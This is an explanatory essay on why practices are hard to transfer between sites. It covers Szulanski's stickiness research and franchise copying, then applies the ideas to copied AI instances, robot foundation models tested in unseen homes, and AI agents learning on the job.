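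He divided each transfer into four stages. Suppose a hospital group learns that one of its laboratories returns blood tests twice as fast as the others. In the initiation stage, managers find out how the laboratory does it and decide whether another one could do the same, which may take months. Implementation begins when they decide to go ahead. The two laboratories exchange people and information, and often adapt the practice to suit the second laboratory. Ramp-up begins on the first day of use. Unexpected problems appear, and the staff try to reach the speed they hoped for. Once the results are satisfactory, integration begins, and the new practice gradually becomes routine.

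More than 60 companies showed interest in the study and eight completed it, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. Those eight provided data on 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as drawing standards and a method of accounting for overheads. Szulanski excluded practices that one person could do alone. For each transfer he sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice (the source), the unit that wanted it (the recipient) and a third party. He got 271 back, a response rate of 61%.

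Most questions had five possible answers, from an emphatic yes to an emphatic no. Szulanski combined the answers into five measures of stickiness. One covered missed deadlines, overspending and disappointed recipients, and each of the others covered the problems of one stage. He also used the answers to score nine possible barriers.

To relate the barriers to stickiness, he used a method called canonical correlation. If *x*₁ to *x*₉ are the barrier scores and *y*₁ to *y*₅ are the stickiness scores, the method finds the weights *a* and *b* that make the two totals

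*a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*₉*x*₉ and *b*₁*y*₁ + … + *b*₅*y*₅

correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87, so the two totals shared about 75% of their variance. All the scores are on a common scale, so a barrier with a larger weight contributes more to the total.

| Barrier | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | It knows too little to recognise, absorb and use the new knowledge | 0.53 |
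| Causal ambiguity | People can't tell exactly why the practice works or fails | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | The two units are distant and find it hard to communicate | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | It sees little benefit in the transfer | 0.18 |
| Barren context | The organisation does little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| Unproven knowledge | The practice has no clear record of success | 0.09 |
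| Source not seen as reliable | The recipient doubts its expertise or good faith | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | It sees little benefit in helping | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | It is bad at keeping new practices in use | −0.25 |

Absorptive capacity depends mainly on what the recipient already knows. A laboratory that has never used automated sorting may not know what to ask one that has. To measure causal ambiguity, Szulanski asked whether the firm had a precise list of the skills and resources the practice needed, and whether people knew how these worked together. An arduous relationship makes tacit knowledge especially hard to transfer, because passing it on may take many conversations.

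Szulanski calls these three factors knowledge barriers and concludes that they clearly matter more than motivation. A firm that pays its units bonuses for sharing may therefore be addressing the wrong problem. He suggests that firms put more effort into improving their units' ability to learn, building closer relationships between units, and working out why their practices succeed.

The negative weight for retentive capacity means that units good at keeping practices in use had stickier transfers. Szulanski surveyed recipients four to eight months after they started using the new practice. He suspects that units good at holding on to routines were still holding on to their old ones, which they first had to unlearn.

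### How far to trust the ranking

The main calculation used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, mostly because respondents had skipped questions about deadlines, budgets and satisfaction. When Szulanski left those questions out, he could use 142. The correlation was then 0.84, and the same three barriers ranked highest. The order of the others changed, so small differences between their weights mean little.

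The questionnaires recorded opinions, and each respondent rated both the barriers and the difficulties. People at a source unit may blame a bad transfer on the recipient's ignorance even if that wasn't the cause. Some of the questions also overlap. Szulanski counted a recipient's lack of skills as a barrier and its failure to know what to ask as a sign of stickiness, so these two scores would tend to rise together anyway.

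The study may also underestimate the role of motivation. Szulanski asked which parts of the transfer each unit "saw benefit in", which could miss a manager who saw the benefit but feared losing status. He acknowledges that transfers abandoned along the way were hard to find. If a unit flatly refuses to share, there is no completed transfer to study. His results are good evidence that willing people often fail to copy each other, but weaker evidence that unwillingness is unimportant.

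### Copying exactly or adapting

Causal ambiguity is a reason to copy everything, as Intel did with its chip plants. Suppose a practice has 20 features, of which five are essential, but nobody knows which. A recipient that changes one feature at random has a 25% chance of changing an essential one. The chance of changing at least one essential feature rises to 60% with three changes and 87% with six.

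Many managers nevertheless believe that local staff should decide what to change, because they know the local customers and habits. Sometimes they are obviously right. One example in MIT Sloan Management Review is selling shampoo in India, where some experts advise Western companies to offer smaller, cheaper packs. Szulanski and Jensen (2006) write in *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* that this traditional approach presumes people can adjust a modified practice until it works without consulting a working example. This is risky when causal ambiguity is high, because comparison with the original may be the only way to find out what went wrong.

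In *Stickiness and the adaptation of organizational practices in cross-border knowledge transfers*, Jensen and Szulanski (2004) found that adaptation made transfers between countries significantly stickier, although they had expected it to make them easier. They analysed 122 transfers, apparently the same ones as in the 1996 study, using structural equation modelling, a method that estimates several relationships at once.

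The result depends heavily on how Jensen and Szulanski measured adaptation. They asked seven questions, including whether the recipient had made unnecessary modifications and whether it had modified the practice against expert advice. A yes to either describes adaptation that nobody would recommend. They also asked whether differences in the recipient's surroundings had forced it to make unforeseen changes. If so, the surroundings may have caused both the adaptation and the difficulty.

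The 1996 study used all three of these questions to measure stickiness. Jensen and Szulanski took them out of the stickiness score and so did not count the same answers twice. But it is unsurprising that answers once used to measure difficulty are related to other answers about difficulty.

They also looked only at changes that recipients made before or during the transfer, and surveyed the recipients early in integration, a stage that can last up to two years. An adapted practice might be harder to introduce but work better in the end.

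### A franchise with twelve standard products

In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012) studied what happened to copies over a longer period. They used records from a large American franchise, a company that sells people the right to run their own copy of its business. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, a 2007 version of the study covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001 and offered photocopying, office supplies and business services. During that time 111 of them closed, after an average of 3.4 years.

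Head office recommended 12 products and specified the share of an outlet's revenue each should bring in, from 36% for the most important to 2% for the least. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales differed from this mix, allowing for its size, past growth, any change of owner and nearby competition. An outlet was twice as likely to fail if its mix differed from the recommended one by one standard deviation, a measure of how much outlets typically vary. The same was true of an outlet that earned one standard deviation more of its revenue from products not on the list.

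About 4.4% of the outlets closed, so doubling the average risk would raise it to about 9%. Most outlets that departed this far from the plan would still have survived the study period, although those that opened near the end had little time to fail.

The study doesn't prove that the departures caused the failures. An owner who followed the plan could still sell little of the main product, so the outlet's sales would differ from the recommended mix. Another might add products because the shop was already in trouble. Allowing for past growth reduces this problem but may not remove it. The researchers also had no data on costs, so they couldn't tell whether the surviving outlets would have earned more by following the plan or departing from it.

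Still, a small change could plausibly do harm. A new product may require different staff and training, which could upset something else the business depends on. Because of causal ambiguity, the owner may not see the connection.

Szulanski and Winter advise managers to copy a working example as closely as they can, and to change it only after matching its results. Jensen gives similar advice based on his research on Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of postal and business-service shops. He studied people in 23 countries who had bought the right to build a network of its franchises and received a detailed 52-week plan for doing so. He told BYU News that headquarters' knowledge was more important than local knowledge, "at least at first", because people who change things before they understand the business cannot innovate successfully.

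As at Intel, starting from a close copy also makes mistakes easier to trace, because there are fewer differences to check. But the advice applies only if an exact copy is possible and works tolerably well from the start. If the original practice breaks local law or needs equipment the new site can't get, the site has to make some changes first.

### When changing the original helps

A perfect copy can be no better than the original, so a firm that only copies stops improving. Suppose each of 100 shops tries a different change, and five of the changes help. The average shop may do worse than if it had copied faithfully, but the chain can still gain if it identifies the five improvements and introduces them everywhere. The franchise study measured the risk of failure for an outlet that departed from the plan, which does not include any benefit to other outlets from what its owner discovered.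 A firm whose practices are very hard to transfer will get little of that benefit.

Local initiative can also reduce stickiness, according to *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies*, a study of organisations that grow by repeating a business format. It found that some departures from the format were side effects of attempts to pass on knowledge. Earlier research had mostly attributed them to inappropriate adaptation or careless drift.

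A firm can also redesign the original so that it is easier to copy. The Oxford vaccine developers did this when they simplified their process to suit more plants. Because they changed the shared process instead of leaving each plant to invent its own version, the plants could still compare results. This avoids much of the danger that advocates of exact copying worry about.

### Which barriers would remain for copies of an AI

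Szulanski studied people, so anything his results suggest about AI instances is an inference. The practices he studied also required many people to work together, and replacing one person with an AI would leave most of the barriers in place. The inference is stronger for a team made entirely of AI instances, like the teams in Patel's automated firms.

If AI instances run the fast laboratory, their operator can copy their weights to a second laboratory. The new instances have the same prior knowledge as the old ones, and so the same absorptive capacity, although the second laboratory may still lack suitable equipment. If the old instances recorded some of what they learned in notes, the operator can copy those too. A gap in absorptive capacity could return if each laboratory fine-tuned its own instances for a year, because the two sets of instances would then have different knowledge and might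 be hard to merge.

An arduous relationship should also matter much less. The new instances already have whatever is in the old ones' weights, so they need few of the conversations through which people pass on tacit knowledge. When they need more information, the operator can send them the complete records. The exception is laboratories owned by rival companies, which may forbid any sharing. Units of one firm mostly don't have that problem.

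Motivation is also less of an obstacle, since an operator can copy weights without persuading anyone to give up time or status. Retention should be easier too, because an operator can replace an instance with an identical one. Some of the ramp-up problems in Szulanski's questionnaire arose because trained people left and the unit had to train replacements in a hurry. But wherever people still work alongside the AI, they may distrust it, prefer their old routines or get little support from their managers. They may also be unconvinced by a practice with no record of success at their own site.

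The weights describe how barriers and difficulties varied together among human transfers. They don't show how difficult a transfer would be if a barrier were completely absent, which may never have happened in any of the eight companies. Adding up the weights of the barriers that disappear for AI copies therefore wouldn't give the share of stickiness those copies would avoid.

Copying removes only some of the causal ambiguity. The operator can copy a skill without knowing why it works, but Szulanski notes that causal ambiguity can also come from poorly understood features of the new site. Even a perfect copy of the skill doesn't remove that ambiguity.

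For example, the instances at the fast laboratory may have learned a schedule that works only because the courier always brings the samples before eight. When the schedule is copied to the second laboratory, where samples arrive throughout the day, a backlog builds up. The original instances can't explain why, because they have never seen a late delivery and so haven't learned that the schedule depends on early ones.

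Identical instances make it easier to find why results differ between sites. If instances with the same weights get results that differ by too much to be chance, the cause must be something about the sites, whereas with human teams it could also be the teams. An operator can also run an unmodified instance beside an adapted one at the same site to check whether the adaptation helped.

Comparing many sites can then narrow down the possible causes quickly. Suppose the operator suspects 20 features, one of which is responsible, and each feature is present at a random half of the sites. If the results are clear, each site rules out about half of the remaining wrong features, so after five sites fewer than one of the original 19 will remain on average. The operator would need more sites if the results were noisy or if the cause were a combination of features. The list also has to include the right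 feature, and the operator might leave out the courier's arrival time if none of the laboratories had recorded it.

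## General-purpose robots in homes they have never seen

The maker of a household robot can't standardize its customers' homes, which all have different cupboards, handles, lighting and clutter. A hospital group can make two laboratories more alike even if it can't work out why one is slower than the other. If a household robot needed weeks of training in each home, few people would buy it.

Several companies hope to avoid that training with a robot foundation model, which learns from many robots, tasks and places and is meant to control robots in new settings. Some of these companies have measured how well a skill learned in one set of homes works in another.

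### One model for many robots

Most robot foundation models are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model trained on internet data to connect pictures with words, then train it to produce movements. The resulting model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", and it outputs a short sequence of movements.

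Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the approach to RT-2, a model Google announced in July 2023. In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did so, although she did not appear in its robot data, because the model had learned her face from the internet and the movement from robots.

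Movements are harder to pool across robots than pictures. Turning the third joint by ten degrees may move one robot's gripper forwards and another's sideways. Robots also have different numbers of arms and cameras, and some take 20 commands a second while others take 50. Developers can convert the data to a common format by scaling every robot's movements to the same range and entering zeros for any joints a robot lacks. But a movement in the right format may still be wrong for another robot. To put a shirt in a bag, a small two-armed robot has to hold the bag open with one arm, whereas a taller robot can do the whole task with one.

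*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) describes an early large dataset, in which 21 institutions pooled over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Models trained on it, called RT-X, improved several robots' performance by drawing on data from the others. But Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that using such models in a new environment still required collecting data there for fine-tuning.

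### π0.5 and a hundred training homes

Physical Intelligence, an American company, tried to do without that step. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes its model for wheeled robots with two arms. The company recorded about 400 hours of these robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes, but this made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest included data from robot arms fixed in place in other homes, data from laboratory robots, and captioned pictures from the web. When someone tells the robot to clean the bedroom, the model first writes a step, such as "pick up the pillow", then produces the movements for it.

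The researchers tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten attempts at each task. These tasks took two to five minutes, and the robots could also clean a whole kitchen or bedroom in 10 to 15 minutes. Black and colleagues say the robots succeeded consistently, but their scoring gives partial credit, so a robot that gets half the dishes into the sink scores about 50%.

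To test how the number of training homes affected performance, the researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in those recordings. Every version was trained on the same number of different examples, so the 104-location version had more variety but not more data. Versions trained on more locations generally performed better. The 104-location version did about as well as a version trained on recordings from the test rooms themselves.

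This is strong evidence that training in many places can substitute for training in the place where the robot will work. But the comparison shows only that local training would have added little to this model. It doesn't show that the model is reliable, because a locally trained robot can also make mistakes, such as dropping plates.

"About as well" is also imprecise. In similar comparisons, the researchers gave each model ten attempts at each of four tasks. If two models each had an 80% chance of success, their results over 40 attempts could differ by 18 percentage points by chance. Giving partial credit reduces the uncertainty, but a real difference of ten points could still go unnoticed.

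Local data was not enough without the rest of the pool. When the researchers left out the other robots and the web data, even the model trained in the test rooms did significantly worse. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a post about the same model, gives figures for a related test in which the robot had to put named objects in the right place:

| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
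|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Recordings from fixed arms in other homes helped most, even though those robots had no wheels. The full model did better with unfamiliar kinds of object than with familiar ones, perhaps because the unfamiliar objects in the test were easier to pick up.

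Black and colleagues also describe the robot's remaining failures. It struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. Sometimes its arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, or it kept opening and closing the same drawer. Training on more homes should help with the handles, but a robot could block its own view in any home.

All these results come from the company that built the model. A review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), cautions that the company's researchers chose the test conditions and that nobody has independently reproduced the home results.

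### How quickly errors fall as places are added

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of variety more precisely, using simpler tasks. People demonstrated each task with an easily carried hand-held gripper. The researchers trained a separate model for each task and tested it on a robot arm with unfamiliar objects in eight new places. To limit bias, they chose at random which model would make each attempt and gave the models identical starting positions. The robots made more than 15,000 attempts in total.

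Each step of a task earned up to three points, and the score *S* was the total divided by the maximum. If *X* is the number of training places, each with its own object, the results roughly followed a power law:

1 − *S* = *β* × *X*^*α*

Here *β* and *α* are constants fitted for each task, and *α* is negative. Each doubling of the number of places therefore cuts the remaining error by the same proportion.

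One task was to pick up a computer mouse and place it on a mouse pad, facing forward. With 32 training places, the score was 0.933. The fitted relation predicts that a score of 0.99 would need 1,191 places. These figures imply that *α* is about −0.53, so doubling the number of places cuts the error by about 31%, and cutting the error tenfold takes about 80 times as many places. A score of 0.999 would therefore need roughly 95,000 places. The 80-fold increase is close to the result of the earlier calculation for rare events with a tail exponent of 2, where cutting the unseen share tenfold took 100 times the data.

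These are long extrapolations from six data points. Lin and colleagues say they had too few points to estimate any error that would remain no matter how many places they added. If there is such an error, adding places might never get the robot to 0.99. The researchers left the prediction of 1,191 places for others to test.

The success rates after training in 32 places were already fairly high:

| Task | Average success in eight new places | Standard deviation between places |
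|---|---|---|
| Pour water into a mug | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
| Place a computer mouse on its pad | 92.5% | 9.7 |
| Fold a towel | 87.5% | 17.1 |
| Unplug a charger | 90.0% | 14.1 |

Some of the variation between places is chance, because there were few attempts in each. Even so, a robot that does well on average may do poorly in an awkward kitchen.

Four people were able to collect all the training data for the towel and charger tasks in one afternoon because repetition added little. With 32 places, performance stopped improving after about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. A robot that spent a year pouring water in one kitchen would improve the shared model much less than robots that spent a day each in many kitchens. Lin and colleagues think tasks that need more dexterity may require more demonstrations.

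The tasks had at most three steps, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the robots would do longer jobs. If a robot completes each step 90% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will finish a ten-step job only about 35% of the time. Robots can often retry a failed step, which helps, but a household job has many steps at which they can fail.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes in 2026

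The largest recent test required robots to finish whole jobs, such as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published the results for its Helix 2.5 model on 17 September 2026. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen. They had practised these tasks elsewhere, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that Figure collected no data in the test homes and did not adjust the model between homes.

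A version trained on the same task examples, but without Figure's general collection of human behaviour, succeeded in only 9% of trials. The collection, Index, consists of videos people record of their own activities. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that every 1,000 hours of video covers 116 different environments, and that 30 minutes of video arrive every second. At that rate, 1,000 hours arrive in 33 minutes. Even if most environments are repeats, Figure can probably gather variety much faster than a company that has to take robots into people's homes.

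The 56% isn't comparable with π0.5's scores, because Figure gave no credit for a half-made bed. If a job had ten equally difficult steps and the robot couldn't correct mistakes, a 56% success rate overall would mean about 94% success on each step.

Figure ran the test itself, and nobody has independently reviewed the results. Its founder, Adcock (2026), says the company rented the homes, which were probably less cluttered than homes with families living in them. He also posted four hours of video, which outsiders can judge better than a short clip. But the published comparison does not include a model trained in the test homes, so it cannot show how many failures happened because the homes were new.

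Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues report testing the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying items or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed significantly more of the individual instructions correctly than π0.5 or the intermediate model, π0.6.

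The company also tested whether π0.7 could use a skill on a different robot. It had trained the model to fold shirts mostly on small, light arms, and had no recordings of its larger industrial arms folding laundry. With the industrial arms, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. The model changed its grip to suit the new arms, lowering the gripper vertically where operators of the small arms usually tilted it.

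A person could teach π0.7 some new tasks by talking to it. To get the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a coach talked it through steps such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. Engineers then used the coach's instructions to train the part of the system that chooses each step. Afterwards, the robot did the task alone about as well as it had with the coach, and nobody had to guide its arms by remote control. If this works reliably, an owner could teach a robot some household routines without recording any movements.

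### Demonstrations, products and human help

Companies also publish many demonstrations that do not test transfer. Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They concluded that transfer to new objects, places and tasks was the main bottleneck, and that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed". They made an exception for folding laundry and tidying, which Physical Intelligence's models had done in unseen homes. The review appeared in February, before the results for π0.7 and Helix 2.5.

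One Google DeepMind robot plugged cables into the front of a computer, and another laced a shoe, taking about four times as long as a person would. Rivière and Denain think the lacing skill might work on other shoes, but DeepMind had not shown that it did. Generalist AI, another developer, also relies on broad training, using a large collection of recordings from real robots. The size of that collection doesn't show that the model's skills transfer, which would require testing it in new places.

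The same caution applies to a video that Figure released in January 2026. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) reports that a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. A robot that performed each action correctly 99% of the time would complete all 61 without a mistake only about 54% of the time. One successful run therefore doesn't show whether the robot is dependable or fails nearly half the time.

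Robots are much more reliable where the owner can arrange the site around them. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of robots that handle goods in warehouses at over 99%, based on interviews with roboticists. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts during a ten-month trial. Market Business News reports that BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage. These changes are modest compared with building one chip plant to match another, but few families would install safety barriers at home.

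Companies that sell robots for less controlled places still plan for human help. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, and says owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it during unfamiliar tasks. Waymo's cars get similar help when they encounter something unusual. Remote help makes a robot useful sooner, but the company needs more staff as it sells more robots, unless each robot needs help less often.

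Physical Intelligence now sells businesses a service, announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), that lets them upload their own recordings and fine-tune a model for their robots and tasks. 中村 (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* ("Companies that build the foundations of AI, companies that develop it on site"), points out that customers must still connect and adjust the robot, check it at the site and deal with failures. One partner, Weave Robotics, uses Physical Intelligence's AI to fold clothes at a San Francisco laundry. A customer might collect data once for a new robot or task and then use the model at many sites, so the service does not show that every building needs its own recordings.

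### Practice that every robot can share

Most of these models learn mainly by imitating people, so they get little practice at correcting their own mistakes. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes RECAP, a method that lets Physical Intelligence's robots learn from their own attempts. A robot tries the task, and a person may step in to correct it. A second network estimates how well the attempt is going, so training can distinguish actions that helped from those that didn't. Engineers retrain the model on the results and repeat the process.

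The researchers tried RECAP on making espresso, folding varied laundry and assembling boxes. It roughly halved the number of failures, and on some of the harder tasks it more than doubled the number of successes per hour. The weights changed only between rounds, so the robot did not improve from one cup of coffee to the next.

Halving the failure rate is a big improvement, but high reliability requires doing so many times. A robot that fails 10% of the time would have to halve its failure rate seven times to get below 0.1%. Later rounds may also help less, because by then the robot will have stopped making its most common mistakes.

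Practice with one coffee machine might teach a robot to make coffee in general, or only to operate that machine. Ai and colleagues provide some evidence that what a model learns from practice is more widely useful, at least to another model. They added recordings of π∗0.6's practice to π0.7's training data. Without further training for any of the tasks, π0.7 matched the separate specialist models on all of them, and had higher throughput in box assembly and in folding the most varied laundry. A version trained without recordings from earlier models' trials did significantly worse.

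This is close to Patel's idea of copies of a worker bringing their experience back to a central model. Physical Intelligence combined the recordings instead of averaging the specialists' weights, which avoids much of the interference that can ruin a merged model. The general model can then run on every compatible robot.

Pooling everything the robots record could still harm the model, because the recordings include clumsy and failed attempts. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes. At work, the robot gets a request for fast, top-quality performance without mistakes. Much like the sign in the earlier two-site example, the labels let one model learn conflicting behaviour without averaging it. When the researchers added poorer recordings of laundry folding, the model trained with labels kept improving, while a model trained without them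 could get worse.

Outside researchers have had trouble checking the practice method. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that the official RECAP code was not available, so it compared its own method with an open-source reproduction of part of the system. The comparison did not show that either method was better overall. The *RePO-VLA* method deliberately makes objects slip or move out of place, then records how to recover. Like staged cut-ins for driverless cars, this provides examples of problems that seldom occur in normal operation.

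### What a household would need

Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market, even at around $20,000. In published tests, robots seem to reach about that level on short tasks in new places, but not yet on whole household jobs. At 90% reliability, a robot that did three jobs a day would fail about twice a week. Most owners could tolerate a badly folded towel, but not a robot that occasionally left a hot appliance on.

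The 2025 and 2026 tests used different tasks and scoring, so they can't show how fast reliability is rising. They do suggest that robots can improve further without years of experience in each home. By Lin and colleagues' relation, a score of 0.99 on the mouse task requires training data from slightly fewer than 1,200 places. A company with 1,200 robots in customers' homes would already have enough places, but customers would have to let it use the recordings. Harder jobs would probably need more homes.

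Training in other homes cannot teach a robot where a particular family keeps its scissors. Black and colleagues list remembering where objects are stored among the abilities that π0.5 needed to improve. The robot could look, ask or keep notes, none of which requires new weights, but it would have to update its notes when people move things or buy new ones. Rivière and Denain observe that no owner would want to retrain a robot after buying new pots and pans. A robot that can start work in an unfamiliar kitchen should also cope when its owner rearranges the cupboards.

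## AI agents that must learn a workplace

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out work in many steps. It could keep notes on what it learns about an office without any change to its weights, just as a household robot can note where the scissors are. It could also read much faster than a new employee. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel imagines AI workers that read all of a company's internal messages and files in minutes.

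People who expect rapid progress can accept that every workplace is different and still think the differences hardly matter. If an advanced system needs only a few hours to learn each site, copied skills will be useful almost everywhere within a day. This argument depends on how well agents learn from experience and how quickly a workplace can provide that experience.

### Where an agent can keep what it learns

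Suppose an agent in an accounts department finds that one supplier sends every invoice twice. It can use this fact for the rest of the session through in-context learning, which means adapting to information supplied while a model runs, without changing its weights. With written memory, the agent can also save a note for later sessions. A skill file contains instructions for a type of task, such as checking for duplicate invoices, and other agents can load it when they need it. Fine-tuning trains the model further and changes its weights, so it could handle the supplier correctly without a reminder.

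| Method | What remains after the session | What other instances can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Nothing, unless the operator saves the session | The saved text, if it fits in their context |
| Written memory | Notes about the site | The notes, though many apply only to that site |
| Skill files | Instructions, sometimes with code | The file, wherever the same procedure works |
| Fine-tuning | Changed weights | The new weights, or an add-on for the same base model |

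Notes and skill files are as easy to copy as weights, and people can read and correct them. But they contain only what the agent managed to put into words, so, like recipes, they can leave out tacit knowledge. For example, an agent may get a sense of a client's taste during a session but fail to describe it in its notes. Fine-tuning can preserve more of this knowledge, but it usually needs many examples and can damage other abilities, as in the merging experiments.

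Current products rely mostly on text for memory. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes large collections of text files that software inserts into the agent's context when they seem relevant. The software sometimes inserts irrelevant files, so an answer about fruit flies can end with a remark about the user's job search. *When Memories Get Good* reports that the model Kimi K2.5 gives too much weight to notes at the start of its context, while newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant ones. It predicts that text-based memory will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

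### Patel's saxophone student

In his essay on automated firms, Patel assumed that AI systems could already do nearly anything a person can. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he explained what he thought they lacked. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small details of what he and his audience liked. The models did not improve this way, no matter how he changed their instructions.

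He compares using models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. He accepts that models learn within a session. Their suggestions for the next paragraph of an essay get better after he has rewritten a few, but they lose this understanding when the session ends. A summary saves only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for the change.

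Patel argued that copying AIs is much less useful while the copies can't learn their jobs. He concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After that, he expected copying to be very powerful, because one AI could combine what its copies learned in every job in the economy.

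In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi thinks Patel could solve much of this with existing tools. He could start each session with a collection of edited examples, and programmers could write the reason for an improvement into the code, where the agent will see it. Zvi also points out that employers invest heavily in training people, sometimes for years, while few have put comparable effort into training an AI worker.

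The saxophone comparison is strongest for skills that are hard to describe, but much office knowledge is easier to write down than how to blow into a saxophone. A language model also starts each session with broad ability, so its notes only need to cover what is specific to the job.

Other critics think fine-tuning could work more like human practice. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Zvi reprints, suggests that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust. Reinforcement learning could do the same, but current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thinks that learning on the job is not the main limit for most useful tasks.

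Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, sees a 50% chance that AI will learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He expects automated AI research to speed up the invention of better learning methods. *AI 2027* describes a crude early form of on-the-job learning, in which developers fine-tune a model on new experience every week and later every day. Reed's objection to automated research applies here too, since the automated researchers would need varied real work to test new learning methods on.

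### How Patel's view changed

By December 2025 Patel was putting more emphasis on skills that only one company needs. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because the training would apply only to the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next week the biologist would have a different small task. People are valuable partly because nobody has to build a training programme for each small task.

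An AI that could learn the task from twenty labelled slides and a short explanation would answer this objection, even if its weights never changed. Patel expected AI companies to release in 2026 something they called continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. He thought a version as good as a person's might take another five to ten years. He doubted that the first company to develop continual learning would dominate the market, because he expected progress to be gradual and competitors to copy each advance.

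Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) presents the opposing case more fully. If employees become useful after six months, perhaps a model could hold six months of experience in its context and never need new weights. The piece argues that this would waste most of what the copies learn. It estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users. Those models are exposed to how organisations work and to their own mistakes, but the knowledge does not get back into the weights.

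He also argued that practice requires a task that can be repeated, as well as a clear measure of success. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software and let each try to add the same feature, but nobody can rerun an election or the first five years of a business to find out which decision mattered. An agent doing that kind of work therefore has to learn a great deal from each event.

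Current training is far from that. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. At 20 trillion, the ratio is 100,000 to one. But this compares a person's whole upbringing with a model's whole training, and a firm cares about how much data an already trained model needs to learn one office. That ratio may be far lower, because the developer pays for general training once and every copy benefits.

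### Could a long context replace learning?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks general training and in-context learning may together be enough. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, he says a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. A programming agent that reads a company's code into its context may learn in one session what would take a new engineer six months. He says unfamiliarity with the company's code is not one of the main complaints he hears about Claude Code.

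Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of the local knowledge is already in the code. Amodei answered that this shows a model can learn a job by reading when the knowledge it needs is written down. Both are right, and their disagreement is about how many other jobs come with such a record. A company could make more of its jobs resemble programming by recording its meetings and decisions.

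Six months of office work may contain only about 2.1 million words, or roughly 2.8 million tokens, assuming 26 forty-hour weeks and the 2,000 words an hour that Patel uses in his estimate of human experience. That is not far beyond the million-token contexts Amodei mentions. Pictures, sound and mouse movements would take up much more space. A model also has to use such a long record well, and Patel notes that users report worse performance with very long contexts.

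Amodei attributes this to models being trained on shorter contexts than they later have to handle, and he sees fixing it as an engineering problem. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* says context lengths have grown 30-fold a year, but that very long contexts will be slow and expensive unless hardware and algorithms improve a lot. Patel had told Amodei that context lengths stayed in roughly the same range for about two years after 2023, so the growth rate depends on which models one counts.

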